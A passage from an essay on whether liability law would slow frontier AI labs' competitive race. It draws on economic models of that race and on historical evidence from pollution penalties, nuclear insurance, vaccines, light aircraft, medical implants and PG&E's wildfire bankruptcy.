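In the race, each lab considers only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. Gan also calculated what would happen if each lab had to count all of it, which is close to the aim of liability. The labs would cut their research from 50 percent of computing power to about 3 percent. By Gan's formula, the period would then last about 37 months, and the risk would fall to 33 percent. That is more than half the improvement a common rule would bring. The prize would still make the labs go faster than under such a rule.

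These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. In the model, no lab could pay damages after a catastrophe, so a real liability rule would have to make labs pay beforehand, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

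*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention or an agreement. In the model, danger arises when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what is known about safety, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh note that holding back would be easier if the firms also bore some of society's losses. If two labs were in this middle range, a modest increase in liability might be enough to rule out the race.

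However, the firms in this model hold back because a disaster at either one destroys both. An ordinary lawsuit ruins only the lab that caused the harm, and its surviving rival may collect the whole prize.

### Rivals with less to fear

A liability rule slows the whole race only if it threatens every serious competitor. Suppose one of the two labs is in a country that ignores American judgments. If the other lab faces a loss above the threshold and slows down, the foreign lab still goes fast and wins 80 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster falls from 19 percent to about 14 percent. If both slowed, it would fall to 8 percent.

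Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that strict rules could push AI development abroad. Foreign developers would still owe damages to Americans they injured, but victims might have trouble collecting from a developer with few assets in the United States. A foreign company with many American customers would be easier to collect from. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. He adds that governments are often immune from lawsuits, so liability would have little effect on labs that a state had taken over.

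Amodei wrote in November that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the post reproduced by Asianet Newsable, Sacks told the labs that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. People often cite Chinese competition as an objection to a pause law, but the objection applies just as well to lawsuits. If Chinese labs would overtake American labs that a law had slowed, they would also overtake labs that had slowed by the same amount for fear of being sued. Liability is more flexible than a law because a lab can speed up again as soon as a rival gets close, but this also means that liability may stop slowing labs when the race is closest.

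Developers who publish their models' weights may also have less to fear from liability, since attacks are harder to trace to them. But free models reduce what other labs can earn. If free models took half of the $600 billion, a lab would gain only $90 billion by going fast, and the threshold would fall from $3,000 billion to $1,500 billion. Gan found that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He points out that in practice labs publish late, keep some research private, and cannot keep what they publish from foreign rivals.

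Large companies with other businesses have more to lose than start-ups. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion races a start-up worth $1 trillion, and either could cause $5 trillion of harm. If the threat of ruin slows only labs with at least $3 trillion to lose, the large company slows down and the start-up does not. The start-up, which could pay victims less, then wins 80 percent of the time.

The large company could avoid this disadvantage by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, because courts seldom make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts. It could also buy a stake in the start-up, as Google and Amazon have done with Anthropic, and lose no more than it invested. Google, at least, does not seem to have held back its products in the autumn of 2026. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, though that is weak evidence of how fast it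 was training the next ones.

### Whether the two leading labs can simply stop

Sacks thinks Anthropic and OpenAI do not need to worry much about the other labs. He told them "you are the ones setting" the frontier. The blogger Alberto agreed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the two companies dominate, and he doubted that others would catch up.

Having fewer leading labs does slow the race. In Gan's model, two racing labs take about 28 months to make the progress that three make in 18. But a duopoly is still a race, as in the earlier example, where the only two labs each went fast because of the other. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Such an agreement would solve a prisoner's dilemma, but two competitors who made one would need the antitrust protection that he told them to stop requesting.

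A lab that slows down by more than its current lead falls behind. Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and he described Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial". If he is right, neither of the two leaders could stop for long before the other, or Google, passed it.

Anthropic had already made its willingness to pause depend on its rivals. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could be sued for negligence at the time, so the prospect of lawsuits was not enough to preserve the pledge.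 The change is weaker evidence about smaller slowdowns, since Anthropic later delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals.

Besides the antitrust waiver, Amodei wanted regulation of every American frontier lab. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he said this would be the most effective way to slow the pace because it would cover labs that refused to cooperate. The article argues that his plan would protect Anthropic from new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest labs. These suspicions are reasonable, but they do not show that the labs could slow down on their own, because labs trapped in a race would ask for the same waiver as labs trying to shut out competitors.

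So far, the labs have coordinated on safety checks but not on how fast they develop AI. In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race because each lab would still gain as much by going faster.

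Amodei also believes that competition can make labs safer, through what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the same practices. If safety attracts staff and customers, a lab loses less by being careful. But a lab can copy a rival's safety tests without slowing its training. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to go faster by staying near the front. In Gan's model, when one of the three labs almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent of computing power to 35 percent. The single lab's restraint reduces risk about 27 percent as much as the same restraint by all three would.

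### Sharing the cost of one another's disasters

As Weil's example of Meta and OpenAI showed, even under strict liability a lab would not pay for the harm it causes by making its rivals hurry. Suppose lab B would go slowly unless lab A sped up. By going fast, A adds 6 percentage points to its own chance of causing a disaster and another 6 to B's. If each disaster would do $1,000 billion of harm, A's decision costs the public $120 billion on average, but A would pay at most $60 billion of that on average, because no court would charge it for B's disaster.

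Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold a lab liable for this kind of harm. B chose to hurry and might have done so anyway.

Friedman proposes that if a lab causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other frontier labs should have to cover the rest, with riskier labs paying larger shares. He based the idea on the associations through which American insurers pay the claims of an insurer that fails. To stop labs from relying on each other's money, he would normally make the responsible lab pay everything it could first. He expects labs to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety tools and agreeing on safer practices.

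In the two-lab example, suppose each lab is worth $1,000 billion and one causes a disaster that does $2,000 billion of harm. If the labs don't share liability, the one that caused the disaster loses everything, and the victims never receive the other $1,000 billion. If they do share it, the second lab pays that sum and is ruined as well.

A lab deciding whether to go fast still has only its own $1,000 billion to lose. Going fast raises its expected damages by $60 billion and its expected winnings by $180 billion, as before, so it goes fast. Sharing may make the lab slightly less careful, because it has less to protect if its rival might ruin it anyway.

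But each lab now cares how fast the other goes. If its rival speeds up, a lab's chance of having to pay for the rival's disaster rises from 4 percent to 10 percent, which costs it $60 billion on average. Sharing liability therefore raises the value of a joint slowdown to each lab from $60 billion to $120 billion, but a lab would still gain just as much by breaking an agreement to slow down.

Charging riskier labs more would give each lab some reason to slow down on its own. Suppose two of three labs are already going fast, and a fast lab counts as twice as risky as a slow one. If either fast lab caused a disaster and left $1,000 billion unpaid, the third lab would owe a third of it if it had gone slowly and half if it had gone fast. With each rival 10 percent likely to cause a disaster, speeding up would add about $33 billion to the third lab's expected bill. That is much less than the $120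 billion a lab still gained by speeding up in the two-lab example. A steeper charge would discourage speed more, and if it depended on the computing power used for training, it would work much like a tax on speed.

Any agreement would also have to survive cheating. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are less likely to hold back if they can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information made the race more dangerous. The two results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to a rival's progress, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can.

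Sharing liability would give labs a reason to let each other's inspectors in, and the outside evaluators Amodei wants could do the checking. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal already, but suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the law to remove any doubt. The labs would then slow down because of a new statute and an agreement between competitors, which is very different from Sacks's advice to "go ahead".

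## What studies of penalties and liability show about company behaviour

The examples so far depend on a company working out what it might have to pay and acting accordingly. Economists and criminologists have tested whether real companies do this. They have often studied polluters, because American regulators keep detailed records of what factories release and which ones pay fines.

### Fines at American paper mills

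Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting its discharges of two common pollutants into rivers and lakes, and had to report those discharges every month. Regulators issued only 24 fines in nine years, about one for every 18 violations, and the average fine was fairly small, at $48,000.

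In the year after a regulator fined one mill, mills across the state were about two-thirds less likely to break their limits. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the one that was, apparently because they now believed the regulator would punish them too. Formal warnings without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

This result supports Sacks and Kessler, because it suggests that a single court judgment against one lab could make all the others more careful, even if the sum was far from ruinous. But the effect on other mills fell from 64 percent in the first year to about 27 percent in the second, so labs might need to see new judgments fairly often to stay careful.

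Only about 2 percent of mills were breaking their limits in an average month, so a two-thirds fall would leave fewer than 1 percent. The mills reported their own pollution and might have hidden more of it after a fine, though Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they reported differently when an inspector was present. Regulators may also have issued fines in unusually bad years, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The study does not show whether mills complied by maintaining their equipment better or by making less paper.

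The size of the fine seemed to matter much less than whether there was one. A fine that was 1 percent larger reduced violations by only 0.11 percent, so doubling a fine would reduce them by about 7 percent. However, Shimshack and Ward counted states with no recent fine as having a fine of zero. Their estimate therefore mixes the effect of a larger fine with the effect of having any fine at all, and 24 fines are too few to separate the two reliably.

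*Certainty of Punishment*, a later study of environmental penalties, points out that earlier research on whether companies obey regulations had never formally compared the likelihood of punishment with its severity, and that findings from other settings conflict. The common belief that likelihood matters more than severity is plausible, but the evidence from paper mills does not prove it.

Large companies may respond differently from small ones. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (2005), Gray and Shadbegian found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger companies reacted less to inspections and more to other kinds of enforcement than mills owned by smaller companies.

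### The wider evidence on punishing companies

A single industry may be unusual, so Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched across many industries for research on whether laws, punishments, inspections and warnings reduce lawbreaking by companies and their managers. They found 265 eligible studies. Many did not report enough information to compare, but Simpson and colleagues used the rest to calculate 25 average effects for different types of enforcement and study.

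Sixteen of the 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would seldom produce a result so large. Two of the four came from studies of inspections and similar regulatory policies, two from studies that combined several kinds of enforcement, and none from studies of punishment alone.

Only combined enforcement worked consistently for both companies and individuals, and its effect was small. Among companies, the correlation between combined enforcement and better behaviour was about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up that drew on 58 studies, reached the same conclusion about combinations.

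This seems to support Marcus's view that liability and regulation work best together, but only weakly. Some of the "combinations" came from surveys that added together a manager's estimates of the chance of prosecution and the chance of an inspection. They did not compare an industry that faces only lawsuits with one that also faces a regulator.

The review could easily have missed a real effect of punishing companies, because most of its averages rest on fewer than ten studies, which measured different offences in different ways. But less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence, which is more worrying for its supporters. For example, studies that made no allowance for other differences between companies found stronger effects than studies that did.

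### Why a rare, enormous penalty may deter less

Suppose a company has $100 million in assets. A regulator could give it a 10 percent chance every year of a $1 million fine, or a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 billion fine. On paper, both policies cost the company an average of $100,000 a year. But the company can't pay more than $100 million, so the threat of the billion-dollar fine costs it an average of only $10,000 a year.

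The companies would also learn much less from the enormous fine. About 20 companies would pay the small fine each year, and managers would regularly hear of someone they knew being fined. Only one company would pay the enormous fine every 50 years on average. If the effect of a fine faded as quickly as it did among the paper mills, most managers would spend their whole careers without a recent case to remind them.

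Managers would also have trouble judging the odds. After ten years without a billion-dollar fine, each company's chance of one might be 0.01 percent a year or 0.001 percent, and nobody could tell which from experience. An executive who wanted to press ahead could honestly believe the lower figure. AI labs have even less experience to learn from, since there are only a few of them and none has yet lost a ruinous case.

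People tend to exaggerate the chance of vivid and frightening events. A founder whose fortune is in one company might dismiss regular small fines as a business expense but worry a great deal about a lawsuit that could wipe out that fortune. An enormous penalty can therefore work well on someone who takes the possibility seriously, but it is less reliable than a moderate one because its effect depends so much on what that person believes.

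### Four ways to respond to liability

A company that responds to the threat of damages can take more care, do less of the dangerous activity, move it into another company, or close down. These responses would have very different effects on the pace of AI development.

| Response | What an AI lab might do | Would it train models more slowly? |
|---|---|---|
| More care | Test models longer and improve security | Only if the precautions delayed training |
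| Less activity | Train fewer models, or serve fewer customers | Yes if it trained fewer models, but not if it only served fewer customers |
| Exit | Close, or give up training frontier models | Yes, but its rivals could take over its customers, staff and chips |
| Moving the risk | Leave dangerous work to a subsidiary or another company | Probably not |

### More care without less production

The best evidence about liability larger than a company's assets comes from a change in American pollution law. The Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites, sometimes long after the sites have closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average and can bankrupt the subsidiary responsible. Courts used to disagree about when the subsidiary's parent company had to pay the rest. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. In others, it was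 usually liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader rules. Parent companies everywhere would be liable only if they had abused the corporate form or run the polluting plant themselves. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used data on nearly 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003 to compare plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where parents mostly had it already. Some parents owned plants in both kinds of region, which let Akey and Appel compare plants with the same owner. They could also compare plants that used the same chemicals.

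After the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. The increase was about 17 percent for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not pollute more. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, whose parents would otherwise have been most likely to have to pay.

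These results are good evidence that Shavell's judgment-proof problem is real. Subsidiaries took less care when their parents no longer had to worry about costs beyond what the subsidiaries could pay. The results also imply that the threat of liability larger than a subsidiary's assets had previously restrained it because a richer parent might have to pay, and an independent lab has no such parent.

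The plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer improvements to their production processes to reduce pollution, but Akey and Appel found no change in how much they produced or how many people they employed. That lack of change is the most important finding for the argument about pace. One likely reason for it is that the cost of preventing ground pollution often does not depend on output. A leakproof waste tank costs the same whether the plant is busy or quiet, so liability affects the decision to buy the tank but has little effect on how much the plant makes. Some of a lab's safety spending is similar, because once the lab has secured a data centre against hackers, it can train one model there or five.

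The study is a limited guide to liability in general. The subsidiaries still had to pay whatever they could, and other pollution laws still applied to them, so abolishing liability might have had a much larger effect. About 85 percent of the records in the study showed no ground pollution. The ruling also reduced liability, and a company that stops buying equipment when liability falls might not buy the same amount when it rises.

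An earlier study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 1999), looked at increases in liability. Many American states had passed their own versions of Superfund, and some imposed strict liability on polluters. The study found that strict liability made accidental releases of toxic chemicals less frequent and less severe. The result held only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that the amount of pollution in a state had influenced its choice of law. As with the *Bestfoods* ruling, the main evidence is about how safely companies operated, and it doesn't show whether they made fewer chemicals.

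### Less drilling by small producers

Liability reduced production as well as pollution in the Texas oil and gas industry, but only after the state made producers insure against damage. Small businesses run many American wells, and some own only one or two. If a well contaminates the groundwater, a small producer can go bankrupt and leave the cleanup to the public. A 2001 Texas law required producers to buy bonds, under which a private insurer promises to pay for damage that the producer cannot afford. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set the price based on a producer's finances and safety record.

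Suppose a well would earn its owner $20,000 but has a 10 percent chance of a leak that would cost $300,000 to clean up. An owner with only $50,000 would expect to lose $5,000 from a leak, so he would operate the well. If he had to insure the remaining $250,000, a fair premium would be $25,000. He would then expect to pay $30,000, more than the well would earn, so he would stop. A larger company with better equipment might have only a 2 percent chance of a leak, so it would expect to pay $6,000 and could still profit from the same well.

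Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found much the same pattern in practice. Producers came under the new rule at different times, as they renewed their licences, so he could compare those already covered with those still waiting. Small producers cut their output, and their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

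The small producers' response is the closest parallel in these studies to a lab slowing down, but most of the oil was still produced, only by different owners. A similar rule for AI might force out a lab that could not afford insurance, and a richer rival could then take its customers and hire its engineers. This would probably make AI safer if the rival was more careful. It might also slow development a little by leaving fewer labs competing, as Gan's model predicts, but the remaining labs would have more money to spend on training.

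The Texas results support compulsory insurance much more than reliance on lawsuits. Before 2001, small producers were already liable for the damage they caused, but many could avoid paying by going bankrupt. Their behaviour changed when a new statute prevented this. The insurers could also base their prices on producers' safety records, which is not possible for AI catastrophes.

Paying for oil pollution in Texas is still difficult. In January 2026, the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet discussed a small oil company that had polluted a water reserve belonging to the city of Midland. She said there is often little money left by the time a bankruptcy court considers environmental costs (Haynes Boone, *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve*, 2026).

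### Moving the danger into smaller companies

In Texas, liability with compulsory insurance moved production from weak companies to strong ones. When insurance isn't compulsory, liability can push dangerous work from strong companies to weak ones.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take many years to cause disease. A large manufacturer that exposes its workers to toxic dust while making a component may face enormous claims in 30 years, when it still has plenty of money to lose. It could instead buy the component from a small company that keeps few assets, which can pay out its profits every year and close before anyone falls ill. The sick workers would then have no one they could sue for meaningful compensation.

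Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They concluded that large companies may often be shedding dangerous work to protect their assets.

New small companies are not proof that businesses are dodging liability, because higher liability can also raise prices or drive out established producers, which makes room for newcomers who have no intention of dodging claims. Austin and Alberini found that small firms, which bankruptcy partly shelters from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. After *Bestfoods*, a large company could also get much of the protection of using an outside supplier by keeping the dangerous work in a subsidiary.

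AI labs would find it hard to leave frontier training to a small company with few assets, because training costs too much. They could more easily shift some of the risk that comes from using models. A lab might, for instance, stop selling automated hacking tools itself and license its model to start-ups that sell them. If a tool then caused a disaster, the start-up might have no money to compensate victims, and the lab might blame the start-up. The licence fees would help pay for the lab's next model, and under ordinary negligence law the arrangement might save the lab from some lawsuits. Strict liability for the original developer, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, would remove that protection.

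How long the harm takes to appear also matters. A company that handles asbestos has decades to move its money, but a lab would have to shift the risk of a cyberattack to another company before the attack happened, and a court might be suspicious of an arrangement made for that purpose.

### Why AI labs may respond differently

None of these studies covered a race in which the winner takes most of the market. A paper mill that stops for a month to repair its equipment can sell paper again the next month. Oil that a Texas producer leaves in the ground will usually still be there next year. These companies could slow down at a modest cost, yet the chemical plants adjusted their precautions without changing their output. A lab that could lose its lead by waiting has a much stronger reason to adjust its precautions without slowing down.

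Newer research has not filled this gap. Plausibly Exogenous (2025), in *Pollution*, lists a 2025 study by Chen that uses another change in cleanup law. This was a 2002 act that protected buyers of industrial land from liability for earlier contamination. The study helps explain how companies sell polluted property, but those companies were not racing each other to a prize. Lin and colleagues' study of shareholder lawsuits did measure research spending, but across ordinary industries.

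The harms in these studies were also familiar. Companies knew which chemicals were toxic and could look up what earlier cleanups had cost. Nobody has yet caused an AI disaster on the scale that Amodei fears, so executives have to guess how likely one is, how much damage it would do and what a court would make them pay. The mills that Shimshack and Ward studied became more careful after seeing a neighbour fined, but if the harm is a catastrophe, the first example might come too late.

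Liability could slow AI labs more than it slowed the polluters, because a model's most dangerous abilities may be hard to separate from its most valuable ones. Pollution is a by-product, so a factory can often remove it and still sell the same paper or steel. But the skill a model uses to find and repair weaknesses in a bank's software could also help a criminal break in. If testing and security could not reduce the danger enough, a lab could cut its expected liability only by restricting the model, delaying its release or not training it at all. Restricting the model would usually be the cheapest option, and it need not slow training.

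## What industries did when liability threatened to ruin them

Companies in several other industries have faced claims that could have ruined them, or that far exceeded what an activity could earn. Many stopped the activity or cut back, which supports Sacks and Kessler more strongly than the studies of polluters do. But governments that wanted the activity to continue usually capped the liability or took it over.

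### Nuclear power before 1957

Until 1954 the American government owned every reactor in the country and carried the risk of an accident. As Congress prepared to let private companies build reactors, Francis McCune of General Electric warned that an accident could cost more than any company or insurer owned. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how he urged the government to cover whatever private insurers could not. Congress passed the law in 1954 without that cover, because nobody had studied the problem and the first private reactor was years away.

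In 1957 a government study estimated that a severe nuclear accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. By then insurers had formed three pools that could together offer $60 million to $65 million in coverage for each plant. That was about four times as much as they had ever made available to another industry, but less than 1 percent of $7 billion.

Nuclear industry spokesmen told Congress that companies would not take part unless Congress limited their liability. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the law that followed, a Westinghouse vice president testified that his company would not build even a test reactor without protection. The companies were asking for this protection, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In 1955, Westinghouse and three utilities had told officials they were willing to wait while insurers studied the problem.

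One of those utilities, Consolidated Edison, was already planning a reactor. Its president said the reactor would pose no risk for three or four years, and he expected insurers to find a solution by then. An AI lab could reason the same way while training a model whose dangers seemed a few years off.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The act limited total liability for a single nuclear accident to $560 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the other $500 million. By 1978, private companies were operating 63 nuclear plants.

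Opponents of the Price-Anderson Act argued that its limit on liability would make nuclear companies careless, and a federal judge agreed. The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Burger accepted the judge's finding that, without the act, Duke Power would probably not have finished the two plants in the case. But he thought the company still had good reasons to be careful, because it needed a licence and its own losses in an accident might bankrupt it. The accident at Three Mile Island a year later supports his point about losses. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $973 million.

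In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. After a serious accident at any plant, every owner of a large reactor would have to contribute. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the owners' contributions and private insurance could cover the whole $560 million.

This system resembles Friedman's proposal that AI labs pay for one another's disasters, but it protects the surviving companies from ruin. An owner would pay no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The total available has grown to more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage. If an American accident caused as much, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and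 the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

### Vaccines from 1976 to 1986

In 1976 the American government feared an epidemic of swine flu and asked drug companies to make enough vaccine for the whole population. The companies' insurers planned to end their cover on 30 June. One manufacturer, Merrell, broke off contract talks in May because it wanted the government to pay most of any legal costs. At the end of July, before mass vaccination had begun, the insurers decided not to cover the vaccine on any terms.

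In August, Congress gave way and made the government liable in place of the manufacturers, to encourage them to supply the vaccine, as Judge Stapleton explained in *Gaul v. United States* (1984). Vaccination started on 1 October and stopped in mid-December, when officials found that vaccinated people were more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

The insurers had been right to expect a flood of claims. By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,000, for a total of about $3.16 billion, according to the *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* by GAO, which audits government spending for Congress. The government had paid only 11 of them, for $36,600 in all. The total claimed is a poor guide to what courts would have awarded, but it was almost 14 times the $230 million of insurance that the manufacturers eventually obtained.

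GAO urged Congress to settle who would be liable before the country needed another mass vaccination. It suggested the government might take on all liability for producing a vaccine if health officials continued to test and approve every batch.

Routine childhood vaccines ran into similar trouble a few years later. Parents blamed the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children, and by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

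In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by them. Claimants had to apply to the fund before they could sue, and manufacturers were no longer liable for unavoidable side effects. The programme now covers most routine vaccines, and the government has modelled another programme on it for emergency products such as pandemic vaccines, according to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*.

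The economist Amy Finkelstein later studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 protection from lawsuits. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports her finding that clinical trials of new vaccines rose about 2.5-fold. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of liability. But it suggests that companies develop new products faster when a government reduces the legal risk of selling them and makes them more profitable.

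### Light aircraft before 1994

A light aircraft can fly for 40 years or more, and in most American states the victims of a crash could sue the manufacturer no matter how old the aircraft was. By the industry's own figures, its liability costs rose from about $24 million in 1977 to more than $200 million in 1985. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 small aircraft of all kinds in 1978 and about 900 in 1994.

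When Cessna stopped production, it remained liable for the thousands of aircraft it had already sold and avoided only the claims that new aircraft would have brought. A lab that stopped training new models would likewise remain liable for harm caused by its old ones, so that liability alone gives it no reason to stop.

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, as it had promised to do if the law passed. But American manufacturers delivered only about 2,800 small aircraft in 2000, less than a sixth of the number in 1978. High interest rates, fuel prices and a large stock of good used aircraft had also hurt sales in the 1980s, so liability explains only part of the decline.

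In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that aircraft had fewer accidents once they were old enough for the law to shield their manufacturers from liability. Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer expect compensation. People who use AI systems could react the same way, but the targets of a cyberattack have much less control over the danger than a pilot does.

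### Suppliers of implant materials in the 1990s

The best measurements of how the fear of lawsuits affects invention come from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek, a small company, was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked its product until the implants started to break apart and damage patients' bones. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990.

The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

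Lawsuits over silicone breast implants broke out at about the same time. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey of suppliers, about 60 percent were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded that implant makers promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs and prove that they could afford to.

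Galasso and Luo explain this with a simple model. Suppose a plastic costs almost nothing to make, and the most that customers would pay for a unit is spread evenly between nothing and $1. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half of the customers buy. If each unit adds 40 cents of expected liability, the best price rises to 70 cents and only 30 percent of the customers buy. If each unit adds more than $1 of expected liability, no customer would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier stops selling to that industry and keeps its other customers.

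Galasso and Luo then compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the original problems might have discouraged inventors directly. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. Falling demand for implants would have affected both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

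The suppliers' own research did not slow down. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo found no fall in patenting of the plastics themselves, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of the market.

An AI lab may be more like DuPont than like Vitek. It sells the same model to hospitals, banks and thousands of start-ups, many of which could not pay the damages from a disaster. If lawsuits over medical software became too expensive, the lab could stop supplying the companies that make it and keep training models for everyone else. Those companies would invent less, but the lab's own pace might hardly change. The comparison fails if the danger comes from the model itself, because the lab cannot avoid that danger by dropping one group of customers.

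In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not design or make the implants. Implant patenting recovered relative to other devices about four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost inventions cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, though they did not subtract the benefit of fewer implant failures.

Other research finds that liability often has the opposite effect. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, measuring liability by what each spent on insurance relative to sales. When liability costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs did more research on their products, apparently to make them safer. Liability raised research spending by about 15 percent at the average level of cost, but reduced it when costs were very high.

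Companies with ambitious new products may spend more on both research and insurance, so this pattern doesn't prove that liability caused the spending. But Galasso and Luo found something similar in an earlier study of doctors. When American states made doctors harder to sue, inventors patented fewer medical devices, probably because doctors had less need for equipment that prevented injuries. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo's later study of lawsuits against device makers, found no slowdown in the companies' patenting and some sign that they developed safer devices.

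It is unclear where an AI lab would fall on Viscusi and Moore's curve. The worst possible lawsuit against a lab is enormous, but Viscusi and Moore measured what companies paid for liability each year. If a lab thinks a disaster is very unlikely, its expected liability is small compared with its sales. At that level, their results would suggest that liability leads to more research, some of it on safety. Only a lab that thought ruin fairly likely would be on the part of the curve where more liability reduces research.

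### PG&E and the California wildfires

The electricity company PG&E's response to ruinous liability came close to a deliberate slowdown. Its equipment started several large wildfires in northern California in 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California courts make electricity companies pay for property that their equipment burns, even if the companies were careful. In January 2019 PG&E estimated that it might owe more than $30 billion and filed for bankruptcy.

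PG&E could inspect its lines and trim trees, but it could not quickly make all of its about 100,000 miles of overhead line safe. It had already begun switching off lines in dangerous weather, and it did so on a much larger scale after the bankruptcy. In October 2019 it cut off power to more than two million people. A line without power cannot start a fire, so PG&E was reducing its activity when the risk was greatest. The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be to stop a training run when tests showed the model was becoming dangerous.

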